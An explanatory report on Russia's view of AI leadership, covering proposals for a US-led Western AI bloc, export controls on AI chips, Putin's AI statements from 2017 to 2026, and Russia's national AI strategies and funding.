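# Russia's view of AI leadership and its options against a Western AI bloc

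## What is a Western AI bloc, and where does Russia stand in AI?

States are competing in artificial intelligence (AI), and the United States and China are far ahead of the rest, including Russia. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, and its president said in 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world, but the Kremlin's spokesman now admits that Russian AI models cannot compete with the best American ones. Some people in the American AI industry and in Washington want the United States and its friends to pool their strengths, take a decisive lead in AI and hold it. This bloc would not include Russia. How much Russia has to fear from it, and what Russia could do, depends first on how much of the bloc exists and how far behind Russia is.

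A Western AI bloc would be a US-led group of states that pools chips, models and rules to stay ahead of rivals in AI. No treaty creates one. The phrase refers both to a fairly complete proposal and to several existing arrangements that omit much of it.

### Models, compute and chips

A foundation model is trained on a broad range of data, and developers can then adapt it to many tasks, from translation to writing software. Russian officials often call it a "fundamental model." Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which also cost the most to train. Since the leading models keep improving, a country can improve its own every year and still fall further behind.

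Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run these models. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter (a value the model learns in training) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly the scale of a good, freely downloadable model from 2024, though frontier runs are much larger.

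AI developers use accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs, instead of ordinary processors. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) of the American firm Nvidia. Their supply chain depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC's most advanced production depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. A few friendly governments can therefore hope to decide who gets the chips.

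Open-weight models are harder to withhold than AI chips, which customs officers can stop at a border. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt it, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

### The entente proposal

The best-known proposal for a Western AI bloc comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. The essay is mostly about AI's potential benefits. Amodei expects "powerful AI" to squeeze a century of scientific progress into a decade or so and, as Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* puts it, perhaps even to secure the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. He does not think this hegemony would come by itself, so he proposes a strategy for achieving it, which he calls an "entente".

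In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies first secures its own supply chain, builds AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, to gain a clear lead, even if only a temporary one. It then uses that lead to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offers a share in the benefits of powerful AI (the carrot) to a growing group of countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries join, the holdouts become more isolated. Amodei hopes that eventually even they will be better off giving up the competition and accepting the benefits than facing a stronger opponent.

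The whole strategy depends on the first stage. If the bloc's lead is small, or its rivals catch up within months, the bloc has no stick and not much of a carrot. Amodei calls the strategy his current guess and says it would be very hard to carry out. He also describes the hoped-for result as an "eternal 1991", which an American reader may take as a pleasant reference to the end of the Cold War, but in Moscow 1991 is the year the Soviet Union fell apart.

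Others besides Amodei use the name. Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the RAND Corporation, a think tank with long ties to the US military, uses it, and that other people in these circles privately say "hegemony" or "crush China". He thinks the plan is flawed and bad for American security. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects to the plan's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies.

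### Which parts exist

The United States and its allies have gone furthest in denying rivals access to AI hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms make much of the machinery for producing such chips, added their own export licensing in 2023. Russia lost legal access to these chips under sanctions imposed after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

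On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released an interim rule on remote access to chips, the newest layer of its export controls. Earlier controls applied to shipments, so a Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips, Nvidia's more advanced line, could still rent time on them in a South-East Asian data centre, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation.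 The rule can also cover chips already in a foreign data centre if the operator later starts serving such a customer.

The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and training runs typically achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 750 H100s would take about eight months to finish the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP run described above, and more than sixty years to finish one a hundred times larger. The rule therefore still lets a company in a listed country rent enough chips for modest work, but not enough to train frontier models.

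Russia is one of the embargo group's 22 members, but it does not seem to be the reason for the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the main aim as stopping companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of American compute abroad. Washington designed many of the restrictions Russia faces with China, a larger rival, in mind.

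The supply-chain part is called Pax Silica. The US State Department launched the group in December 2025 to secure everything AI hardware depends on, from critical minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration. It comes closest to Amodei's first stage, a coalition that secures its own supplies, though a shared wish for reliable minerals and chips falls short of a shared plan to win. When the foreign ministers of the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) met in Atlanta on 31 October 2026, their statement linked initiatives like Pax Silica to "the future of economic growth", as quoted in The Tribune's *Quad unveils $85 million trusted AI initiative*.

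At the same meeting, the ministers promised something closer to Amodei's carrot, more than $85 million in technical and financial help to widen access to "trusted" AI across the Indo-Pacific. Part of this help would come through a new body, the Quad SI Accelerator. The ministers also agreed to look for chokepoints in the supply of chips and AI hardware before these cause disruption. The Tribune's *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* adds that the statement did not specify how much each country would pay or how the four would distribute the money.

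The leaders took this up in Manila on 17 November. "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term. A footnote in the official text, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), explains that in Australia, India and Japan the term refers to artificial intelligence. The programme is more modest than its name suggests. According to the release, the four countries intend the Accelerator to "coordinate and fund" efforts on access, deployment and technical assistance in the region. The release does not mention building frontier models together, pooling compute or sharing military AI. The $85 million is less than 2 per cent of the $4.8 billion that, according to The Tech Portal, one Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, spent on Nvidia chips in two years.

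President Trump's description was more ambitious. He said in Manila that he wanted the technology "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests", according to The Straits Times' *Trump makes AI push with Quad leaders as China rivalry grows*. His wording is similar to that of Amodei's essay.

### What does not fit

American policy has not followed that line very consistently. The entente depends on denying chips to rivals, but the United States has been selling them to China, its main rival. In 2025 Trump dropped a ban on sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to fit under earlier export limits. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the decision to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who argued that America gains if China depends on American-designed chips. His theory of how to stay ahead is coherent, but it is the opposite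 of Amodei's. Washington later also allowed limited sales of the stronger H200 to China under licence.

Washington has not treated its partners much like members of a bloc either. It came closest with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, in which the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it. The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt even when they operate in those countries and, as Katten notes, need only report monthly.

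This fits Trump's stated preference for keeping the best technology at home. He told CBS News in November 2025 that only the United States would get the most advanced chips. A country in that position has customers, suppliers and perhaps allies abroad, but it isn't really pooling anything with them.

The Quad is also an odd core for a Western bloc. It has no European members, so it excludes the governments that Russia regards as its nearest Western adversaries. Its leaders had not met since September 2024, which the analyst Dhruva Jaishankar, in *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement*, attributes largely to disputes between India and the United States over tariffs and Trump's dealings with Pakistan's military. He also cites US friction with Japan and Australia over defence spending and nuclear submarine technology, and a softer American line on China.

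Trump's schedule also raises doubts about a Western bloc. When he met the Quad in Manila, he was two days away from a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and The Straits Times reported that a three-way summit with Xi and Vladimir Putin was to follow. Whatever Trump wanted from that summit, it is not obvious that a leader set on isolating Russia and China would have scheduled it. From Moscow, the Western AI bloc must look like a coalition that may never form, though the restrictions on hardware are real and getting tighter.

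### Where Russia stands

Two international rankings place Russia well behind the leading countries in AI. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* cites Stanford University's 2024 Global AI Vibrancy Ranking, which scored countries on research, talent, investment, infrastructure and policy and put Russia 28th of 36. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that the 2024 index from Tortoise Media, a British news company, ranked Russia 31st of 83 on implementation, innovation and investment, with the United States first and China second.

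The two results are nearly the same, since 27 countries rank ahead of Russia in one list and 30 in the other. The second looks much better because Tortoise included many more countries with little AI activity.

A rank around thirty is harder to interpret. Such an index converts a set of chosen indicators to a common scale, weights them and adds them up. The total reflects the breadth of a country's AI sector across papers, graduates, start-ups, investment and government plans. A small rich country can do well on all of these without having its own large language model, while Russia has at least two families of such models. Neither ranking shows whether a country could train a frontier model if it decided to, which matters most in a contest over AI dominance.

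Russia's AI capability is also hard to measure. Stanford takes some of its talent data from LinkedIn, which Russia has blocked since 2016. Ordinary trade statistics miss smuggled chips, and no public data covers secret military work. Sokolov, a Ukrainian military analyst, thinks Russia is losing the AI race overall but has still fielded AI-enabled weapons that matter in battle. So the rankings probably understate what Russia can do with AI in a war. There is much less reason to doubt them on Russia's distance from the frontier, since broader indicators also show it lagging. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, ranks Russia 28th for human capital and research but 62nd for knowledge and technology outputs. Russia spent about 0.94 per cent of its GDP on research and development in 2023, while China spent 2.6 per cent of a far larger economy. According to the Atlantic Council,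 scientists have emigrated and the state has cut civilian research since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Russian assessments are not much more favorable. In late 2025, an office that the government had set up in 2023 at the Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow, estimated on its website that Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Taken literally, this would put Russian models where American ones were between late 2020 and late 2022, just after ChatGPT was released. That seems too low for the chatbots Russians use, if only because Russian developers can start from open-weight models published by someone else. The estimate is more plausible for what Russia could build unaided.

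In July 2026 Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, admitted that Russia's main language models "cannot compete with the leading language models of the Americans". He was speaking at the Territory of Meanings forum about GigaChat, the model of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and the models of the internet company Yandex. According to *Песков*, a report by the Russian news service NSN, he said that these models were at a very high level and were fighting for the home market, but that Yandex had taken the "first stone" of its platform from abroad. He hoped that Russia would narrow the gap by "inhuman efforts" and said it was still among the five countries in the race.

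NSN reported in its headline that Russia was dropping out of the race among the leaders, which goes slightly further than Peskov did. His two claims are compatible. Few countries have companies that train their own large language models, and Russia might well rank fifth by the number of such companies, whatever its rank for start-ups and papers. But his admission that Russia's best models lose to American ones is better evidence than his top-five claim, because a Kremlin spokesman has every reason to put Russia in the top five and no obvious reason to tell a domestic audience that its models are worse. The admission also agrees with what outsiders find. Even if Russia is fifth, it could still be years behind the top two.

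## What did Putin mean by saying the leader in AI would rule the world?

Vladimir Putin made the remark to schoolchildren on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year. The sentences around it suggest that he was at least as worried about someone else leading in AI as he was eager for Russia to lead, although Western commentary has quoted it ever since as a statement of Russian ambition. He revised the remark in November 2026.

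### What he told the schoolchildren

Putin made this famous remark in the Yaroslavl Region, north-east of Moscow, during a televised "open lesson" that the Kremlin expected more than a million children to watch. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), a transcript of his opening remarks, the pupils saw films about nuclear icebreakers, Arctic shipping, a space launch centre and telemedicine. He did not mention AI in those opening remarks and evidently spoke about it later, while talking with the pupils, so the remark was probably not a prepared statement of policy.

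He told them that AI brings "colossal opportunities and threats that are difficult to predict now", as quoted in SBS's *Putin* (2017). His well-known next sentence appeared in GantNews as "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The Russian for "ruler of the world" is *vlastelin mira*. *Vlastelin* is a grand, rather literary word for a lord or master, which Russians know from the title of *The Lord of the Rings*. English translations vary between "ruler" and "master".

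Headlines usually quoted only Putin's claim that the leader in AI would rule the world. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, took him to mean that control of AI would be crucial to global power. That reading is fair but incomplete, because Putin also said that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position". GantNews has a milder version, in which it would be better to keep a monopoly out of any one "pair of hands". It is also unclear whether he had countries in mind, since AIwire's *Putin* (2017) pointed out that his "leader" and "someone" could be a company or a region as well as a state.

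Putin then promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its AI technology with the whole world, as it already shared nuclear technology. Amodei later made a similar comparison, with Atoms for Peace. Russia's nuclear sharing consists largely of selling reactors, and a country that buys one usually relies on Russian fuel and servicing for many years, so sharing on those terms preserves the leader's position. The promise therefore softens Putin's remark less than it seems to, though it does show that he was thinking of influence over customers as well as conquest.

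Putin predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a side that lost its drones to the enemy's would have "no other choice but to surrender". This was the closest he came to explaining how leading in AI could let a country rule others. The war in Ukraine has supported his prediction about drone warfare much better than the one about surrender, since both armies lose huge numbers of drones and build more.

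In his opening remarks, Putin told the children that some countries had far more people than Russia and that others had better technology and more effective administration. He called these countries competitors, not enemies, and said Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to maintain its sovereignty. So in 2017 he was already describing Russia as a country that was behind and had to work hard to remain independent.

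### From ruling the world to ruling the Russian market

Putin made most of his later statements on AI at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference in Moscow. In the published extract from his 2020 remarks there, he called AI the basis of humanity's next leap forward and again compared it with nuclear energy, which people can use for good or ill. He did not return in that extract to the question of who would lead in AI.

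By November 2023, Putin was describing the AI monopoly he opposed as Western. He announced that he would soon approve a new AI strategy and said that "monopolistic dominance of such foreign technology in Russia is unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", AP reported. He complained that many systems had learned from Western data and reflected Western ethics and norms to which Russia objects. Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) also reports his charge that some Western search systems and models ignored or "cancelled" Russian language and culture.

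In 2017 Putin warned that somebody might rule the world with AI. Here, with the words "in Russia", he was warning that foreign AI might dominate the Russian market, and through it what Russians read and think. That is a smaller danger, and a government can do something about it at home with money, rules and blocked websites, without building the best model in the world.

Putin settled on sovereign AI as the remedy, meaning AI that a state can build, run and control without foreign permission. In November 2024 he told the Valdai Discussion Club, a forum where he meets Russian and foreign scholars each autumn, that most AI platforms were foreign and that Russia had to develop its own, according to the AI office at the Higher School of Economics. A year later, at AI Journey, he said, "We cannot permit a critical dependence on systems controlled by others." Sputnik's *Russia Cannot be Dependent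 on Foreign AI Networks, It's Matter of Sovereignty* (2025) reports that he called this a matter of state and technological sovereignty, and even of sovereignty over values.

In the same speech, Putin described language models as a major means of spreading information, able to influence the views of entire nations (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*). TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries* reports him saying that countries, and not only the largest companies, were now competing to have their own fundamental models. Having one's own model is again a lower bar than having the best one.

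On 10 April 2026, Putin said that Russia's sovereignty and, "in the near future, without any exaggeration, the very existence of the Russian state" depended on its ability to match the pace of global change. Life.ru, a Russian news site, reports that he was speaking of AI together with digital platforms and autonomous systems, which in his view are reshaping the economy, defence and the whole life of the country. This is his strongest statement about AI's importance to Russia, but he still said only that Russia had to keep up, not that it had to come first.

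In May Putin was more optimistic, saying that Russia was one of three countries with a chance of creating their own sovereign AI, according to ТВ Центр, a Moscow television channel. The other two are presumably the United States and China. Two months later, Peskov put the number at five. Putin's claim is hard to test because it depends on what "a chance" means. Companies in France and South Korea also train large language models at home, and Russia does not qualify either if the training must be done without any foreign chips. Outside analysts have harshly criticised such claims. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames technological stagnation on the concentration of political power in a small circle.

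Putin also offered in May to share Russian developments with the other members of the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of five former Soviet states, so they could build their own AI platforms. In 2017 he had promised to share such developments with the whole world.

### The button

Putin's most concrete argument for sovereign AI draws on Russia's experience in 2022. At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, he said Russia must not again end up in a situation where "someone presses a button and everything stops working". Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our partners simply left, and that was it." He said they had abandoned Russian enterprises in a difficult position.

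The partners were Western suppliers such as Microsoft, SAP, Oracle and Cisco, which stopped selling in Russia or pulled out after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russian firms that ran their accounts, factories and networks on these suppliers' products had to find substitutes. Putin left the invasion out of his account. The suppliers also withdrew over months, not at the press of a single button, and for a mixture of reasons, including sanctions and their own reputations. But the lesson he draws is sound enough, because Russian companies did depend on products whose makers could leave.

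How far this applies to AI depends on how a company uses it. A foreign chatbot runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can end the service in a minute. Software installed on a company's own machines normally keeps running after the supplier leaves, but it becomes less safe and less useful without updates and repairs. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot switch it off. If being cut off were the only danger, Russia could largely deal with it by keeping copies of good foreign models, which costs far less than training its own.

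Putin also said it was no less dangerous if a program's owners began to use it "covertly and in their own interests", as quoted by the business daily Vedomosti. A downloaded model could in principle carry this risk, since its foreign developer chose the training data and shaped its behaviour. According to Vedomosti's digest of the speech, he warned that employees were quietly using foreign models at work, putting personal data and trade secrets at risk.

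He cited recent research to support his point about hidden influence. The weekly Argumenty i Fakty quotes him on what AI researchers call subliminal learning, in which one language model passes its traits and preferences to another of similar architecture through training data. He said this "certainly" confirmed that a model trained on foreign values would imperceptibly suggest them to millions of people. It does not, because the effect occurs when one model learns from the output of a similar model, which is not evidence of how a chatbot's answers affect the people who read them. Foreign models may well influence their users, but showing that requires separate evidence.

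The research is more awkward for Russia's own developers. If traits pass between models this way, a Russian model that starts from foreign parameters, or learns from text produced by a similar foreign model, could inherit some of them. Peskov had admitted in July that Yandex took the "first stone" of its platform from abroad. By Putin's reasoning, a sovereign model would have to be Russian from the start, which would make it more expensive to build.

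Neither half of the argument requires Russia to lead in AI. A model three years behind the best American one satisfies both halves if it runs on Russian servers and Russian owners control it.

### The revision of November 2026

Putin returned to the 2017 remark in the same speech, with Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, beside him. He recalled saying ten years ago (it was nine) that a country which achieved leadership in AI would become master of the world. "The situation has indeed changed since then, and changed dramatically," Pravda.ru quotes him as saying. "Simply possessing even the latest generation of artificial intelligence no longer guarantees technological superiority". He said it did not guarantee lasting development either, and that to be among the leaders, a country also had to get people and autonomous systems working together and rebuild its management, production,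 economy and social services around that.

Russian media disagreed about whether Putin had changed his position. RBC, a business news outlet, reported that he had revised his words about the "master of the world". Infox, a smaller news site, reported the speech as a repeat of his earlier warning, under a headline saying that the leading country in AI would become master of the world. The full quotation favours RBC's reading, because in it Putin says that things have changed dramatically.

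Infox's view had some basis, though. In 2017 Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule, and in 2026 he said that having the newest AI is not enough to lead. These statements are compatible because he changed his account of what leadership takes, from the best technology to the best use of it. He never said that a country with both would gain less than he once thought. He also said that AI could become an even more powerful weapon, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). A Western planner would be unwise to conclude that Putin no longer cares who leads in AI.

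The new account suits Russia, since a country that cannot afford the newest models has an obvious interest in the view that they are not decisive. In the same speech Putin said that the most advanced models cost more and more, that others were building giant computing centres, and that long-term commercial success was "most likely not guaranteed". He conceded that some countries invest much more money than Russia, but said that Russia's intellectual resources gave it a competitive edge. Pogled.info's *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026), an opinion piece on a Bulgarian website, calls the revision both a sober reading of the market and a move forced on Russia by its shortage of advanced chips. It also puts Russian models within a few percentage points of American ones, which is more than Peskov claims.

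The argument could be right even though it is convenient. A ministry that buys an excellent model but does not change how its staff work will gain little, and a rival with a weaker model and better habits may gain more. The argument is weakest if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, because owning the newest generation, even for a year or two, might then matter more than adopting an older one, however carefully. Nothing in the reports of the speech suggests that Putin was considering that case.

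### Ambition, fear and falling behind

In 2017 Putin made a general claim about whoever leads in AI, and spoke of Russia leading only with an "if". Some readers still take the remark as a declaration of intent, which goes further than his words. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* (2026) says the Russian leadership announced in 2017 that it meant to "seize leadership" in AI. The national strategy of 2019, which named global leadership as a priority, is better evidence of Russian ambition, as are some of Putin's statements abroad. On 19 November 2026, a week before the revision, he told a press conference in Shenzhen that Russia had "global advantages" in AI and companies active in many countries, the state business news agency Prime reported. He gave no measure of these advantages in the passage Prime quotes.

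He said this just after the first three-way meeting between the leaders of Russia, China and the United States, at which, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, they discussed threats from AI. The setting suggests an ambition that does not depend on winning the AI race. In *Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems* (2022), Anna Nadibaidze, who studies Russia and military AI, examined Russia's statements in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. She found that two parts of Russia's idea of itself as a great power guided its position: promoting a multipolar world and being recognised as an equal participant in global affairs. Her study covers weapons diplomacy, so it cannot establish what Putin thinks of language models, but it fits his habit of counting Russia among three countries. A state that wants recognition as an equal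 needs to be included in international talks, and for that it needs an AI programme that others will take seriously, which may be far less advanced than the best one.

Fear of somebody else's control fits more of the record. Putin expressed it in his remarks about a "pair of hands" in 2017, a foreign monopoly in 2023, critical dependence in 2025 and the button in 2026. It also explains why he could play down the newest models and call for Russian ones in a single speech. That would be inconsistent if he wanted superiority, but it makes sense if he wants to avoid being cut off or manipulated, because even a modest Russian model protects against that and a superb foreign one does not. But what he fears has changed. Most of his speeches since 2023 are about foreign AI inside Russia, and he says little in them about what a state with a decisive AI lead could do to Russia from outside. The April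 statement about the state's existence comes closest, and it is very general.

Russia's lag explains the timing of the revision and probably its emphasis on adoption, but not everything Putin said before it. He knew about the gap well before 2026, since he told schoolchildren in 2017 that others had better technology. His claims also did not shrink steadily as the gap became harder to deny. In April he called AI a matter of the state's existence, in May he said Russia was one of three, in July his spokesman admitted that Russian models could not compete with American ones, and in mid-November Putin again claimed global advantages for Russia. He seems to have been choosing a message for each occasion more than gradually changing his mind.

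Russian foreign policy institutes also treat AI as more than a race for the best model. In 2018 the Russian International Affairs Council, a state-founded think tank, published a working paper on the "international and social consequences" of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Geopolitics*, a report from the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, has chapters of about seven pages each on AI and military power and on "information and psychological security", followed by one on deepfakes and political stability. Chapter length is crude evidence, but the report, like Putin's speeches, gives the influence of foreign AI on Russian minds at least as much room as its influence on the battlefield.

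Sergei Karaganov, a foreign policy analyst who has advised the Kremlin, represents a different strand. He is best known for arguing in 2023 that Russia should lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons so that its opponents would fear it again. If he thinks Russia's standing rests on that fear, he would probably tolerate trailing in AI as long as the nuclear arsenal still frightens people, but not if AI threatened the arsenal. This is an inference from his nuclear argument, and he may put the matter differently.

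### What he believes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from speeches, and in most of them Putin was promoting something. The AI Journey conference belongs to Sberbank, which makes GigaChat, so when he tells the audience there that Russia needs Russian models, he is also promoting his host's product. The Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024) describes him touring the bank's GigaChat stand before that year's plenary session.

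The government also uses Putin's words as teaching material. After his Valdai remarks of November 2024, the Education Ministry hurriedly changed the next lesson of "Important Conversations", a weekly patriotic class. Pupils in grades 8 to 11 would now study direct quotations from him, including one that AI "is impossible to ban". Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new ‘patriotic’ lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that the government had never before rewritten the course in mid-term to follow a presidential speech. The official script, dated 18 November, lists patriotism among the lesson's values and appreciation of Russia's contribution to advanced information technology among its aims. The lesson shows what the state would like teenagers to think about sovereign AI, but very little about how the Kremlin would behave if a rival pulled far ahead.

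In one of his rarer unscripted remarks, on 21 September 2017, three weeks after the open lesson, Putin asked the head of Yandex, Arkady Volozh, when AI would "eat us". Volozh was explaining what AI could do during Putin's tour of the company's headquarters. He paused and said he hoped it never would, according to Big Think. Putin may have been joking, but any real worry behind the question was about the machines themselves, not which country owned them. He has since voiced a similar worry publicly. At Valdai on 1 October 2026 he said that the world had yet to learn to live and work with AI, as Prime reported, and he called "digital totalitarianism" anti-human and a dead end, according to the city news channel Moskva 24. He may mean something particular by that phrase, since Russia itself blocks foreign websites.

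Putin's statements against his own interest deserve more weight than his boasts. At Sberbank's own conference he warned that AI projects might not pay off, that the banks lending to them were taking a risk, and that other countries spend far more. A president who wanted only to promote Russian AI would have left these points out. Together with his remark about the button, which rests on something that happened to Russian companies, they make it reasonable to think that he really fears dependence and doubts that Russia can win a spending contest. His statement that the existence of the state is at stake is harder to judge, because a leader can say that without giving anything up. What Russia has spent and forbidden is a better test of whether he meant it.

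## What do Russia's AI strategies and laws commit it to?

Russia has officially aimed to become a world leader in AI since October 2019, when Putin signed its first national AI strategy. Its commitments with numerical targets or legal force are narrower, and most came later. They mainly concern how widely Russians use AI and who controls the models they use.

### The 2019 strategy

Putin approved the strategy in Decree 490 of 10 October 2019. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, published a translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The goals include public well-being, national security and a competitive economy with "leading positions the world over" in AI. Another paragraph refers more modestly to Russia's entry into "the group of world leaders", which implies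 that Russia was not yet in the group.

The strategy, written three years before ChatGPT, also requires basic research to aim at creating artificial general intelligence. It calls this "strong" AI and describes it as able, like a person, to solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. State support for that research must assure Russia's leadership in the techniques that might produce such a system. Read literally, this commits Russia to leading at the frontier.

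The strategy's goals for 2024 were to greatly increase the number of Russian AI papers, citations and specialists, create public datasets and widely used open-source software libraries, and build new high-performance data centres. Russia was also to develop microprocessors "not inferior to their global equivalents" in speed and energy efficiency by then. The goals for 2030 were to make those processors widely available for sale at home and abroad, place Russian AI software companies among the leaders of the world market, and end the shortage of AI specialists.

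Most of these goals are hard to fail because they are worded as a "significant increase" with no number. The exception is the processor goal, which would have required Russia to match, in a little over four years, both the chip designers and the Taiwanese factories that the rest of the world depends on.

CSET criticised the strategy for its vague metrics and its lack of a budget or any means of enforcement. The strategy put a government commission on digital development in charge without saying who led it or to whom it answered. The decree did order the government to set aside money every year from 2020 to 2030 and to write an action plan with target values. By December 2022, CSET (2022) reported, later policies had filled some of these gaps by supplying funds and naming who would receive them.

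CSET also noted that the strategy left out military uses of AI, although the Russian armed forces were already working on them. The strategy lists national security among its goals but gives no applications. Anyone who judges Russia's military AI by this document will underestimate it.

### What changed in 2024

The strategy was supposed to be amended every three years, so an update was due in late 2022. Putin announced the new edition in November 2023 and put research on generative AI and large language models first among its objectives, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. He signed it as Decree 124 on 15 February 2024, with about 40 pages of amendments.

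In the amendments, Russia blames foreign countries for much of its difficulty with AI. According to a passage quoted by TASS, "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" and other market changes in 2022 and 2023 created new challenges, including too little data-processing capacity, weak domestic AI products and a shortage of skilled people. "Unfriendly countries" is Moscow's official term for states that have sanctioned it. Another passage describes these countries' restrictions on access to AI technology as unfair competition.

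Sanctions made these problems worse but did not create all of them. The 2019 text already called for ending the shortage of specialists and producing processors domestically. *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024) lists other weaknesses that the decree acknowledges, including dependence on imported hardware, low adoption by government bodies, poor data and legal barriers. The last three have little to do with sanctions.

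Decree 124 also added definitions, including "large generative models", "artificial intelligence model" and "strong artificial intelligence", according to DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024). The 2019 text had made strong AI an aim of basic research but had not given the term its own entry in its list of definitions, so the new entry shows that the drafters had not dropped the idea. But defining strong AI does not commit anyone to building it, and the targets that officials attached to the new edition are about other things.

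By 2030, according to TASS, Russia aims to have its universities produce 15,500 AI graduates a year, up from 3,000 in 2022. Annual sales of AI development and related services should reach at least 60 billion roubles, up from 12 billion, and 80 per cent of citizens should trust AI technologies, up from 55 per cent. *How AI is developing in Russia*, an article from Gateway to Russia, which promotes the country abroad, adds that the share of economic sectors ready for AI should rise from 12 to 95 per cent. Spending on AI should rise from 123 billion to 850 billion roubles, and AI's contribution to GDP from 0.2 trillion to 11.2 trillion.

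None of these targets requires a model that can compete with the best foreign ones. According to Werner, the new metrics also cover supercomputer power. That metric comes closest to such a requirement, because a country needs supercomputers to train a competitive model. The others measure how much Russians buy, use, study and trust AI.

### Catching up through the federal project

The Russian state funds AI mainly through a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence", which the government approved in 2021. *National strategy*, on Russia's national AI portal, gives the project's funding as 24.1 billion roubles from the budget and 5.1 billion from other sources. At the mid-2026 rate of about 82 roubles to the dollar, the budget share is about $290 million, roughly a fifth of what Russian organisations spent on AI in 2022. Decree 124 then required the government to add AI to the national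 data-economy programme, which runs to 2030.

Slides from 2026 by Russia's Ministry of Economic Development show the thinking behind this effort. They divide the world into three groups. The United States and China lead and set the direction of the technology. Russia, India, the EU countries, South Korea, Japan and others have their own AI products and are "trying to catch up". In the ministry's view, South-East Asia, Africa and South America have none and follow one of the leaders.

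This is a more candid picture than Putin's claim in May 2026 that Russia is one of three countries with a chance of sovereign AI. It also shows why a country with little hope of reaching the top might pay to stay in the middle group, since it would otherwise depend on foreign suppliers, as Putin warns.

The measures in Decree 124 suit a country in that position. Werner lists grants for developers, cheaper computing for researchers and start-ups, support for domestic electronics and steps to increase demand. A follower can also copy published methods, which costs much less than discovering them. But Russia could meet every target for 2030 without narrowing the gap, because the leaders keep improving too.

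### Who is in charge

The 2019 strategy left coordination to a general digital commission. In June 2025 the government decided to set up an AI Development Centre to pick AI projects that work and copy them elsewhere, as www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025) reports. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister who also oversaw the federal project, was to coordinate the centre.

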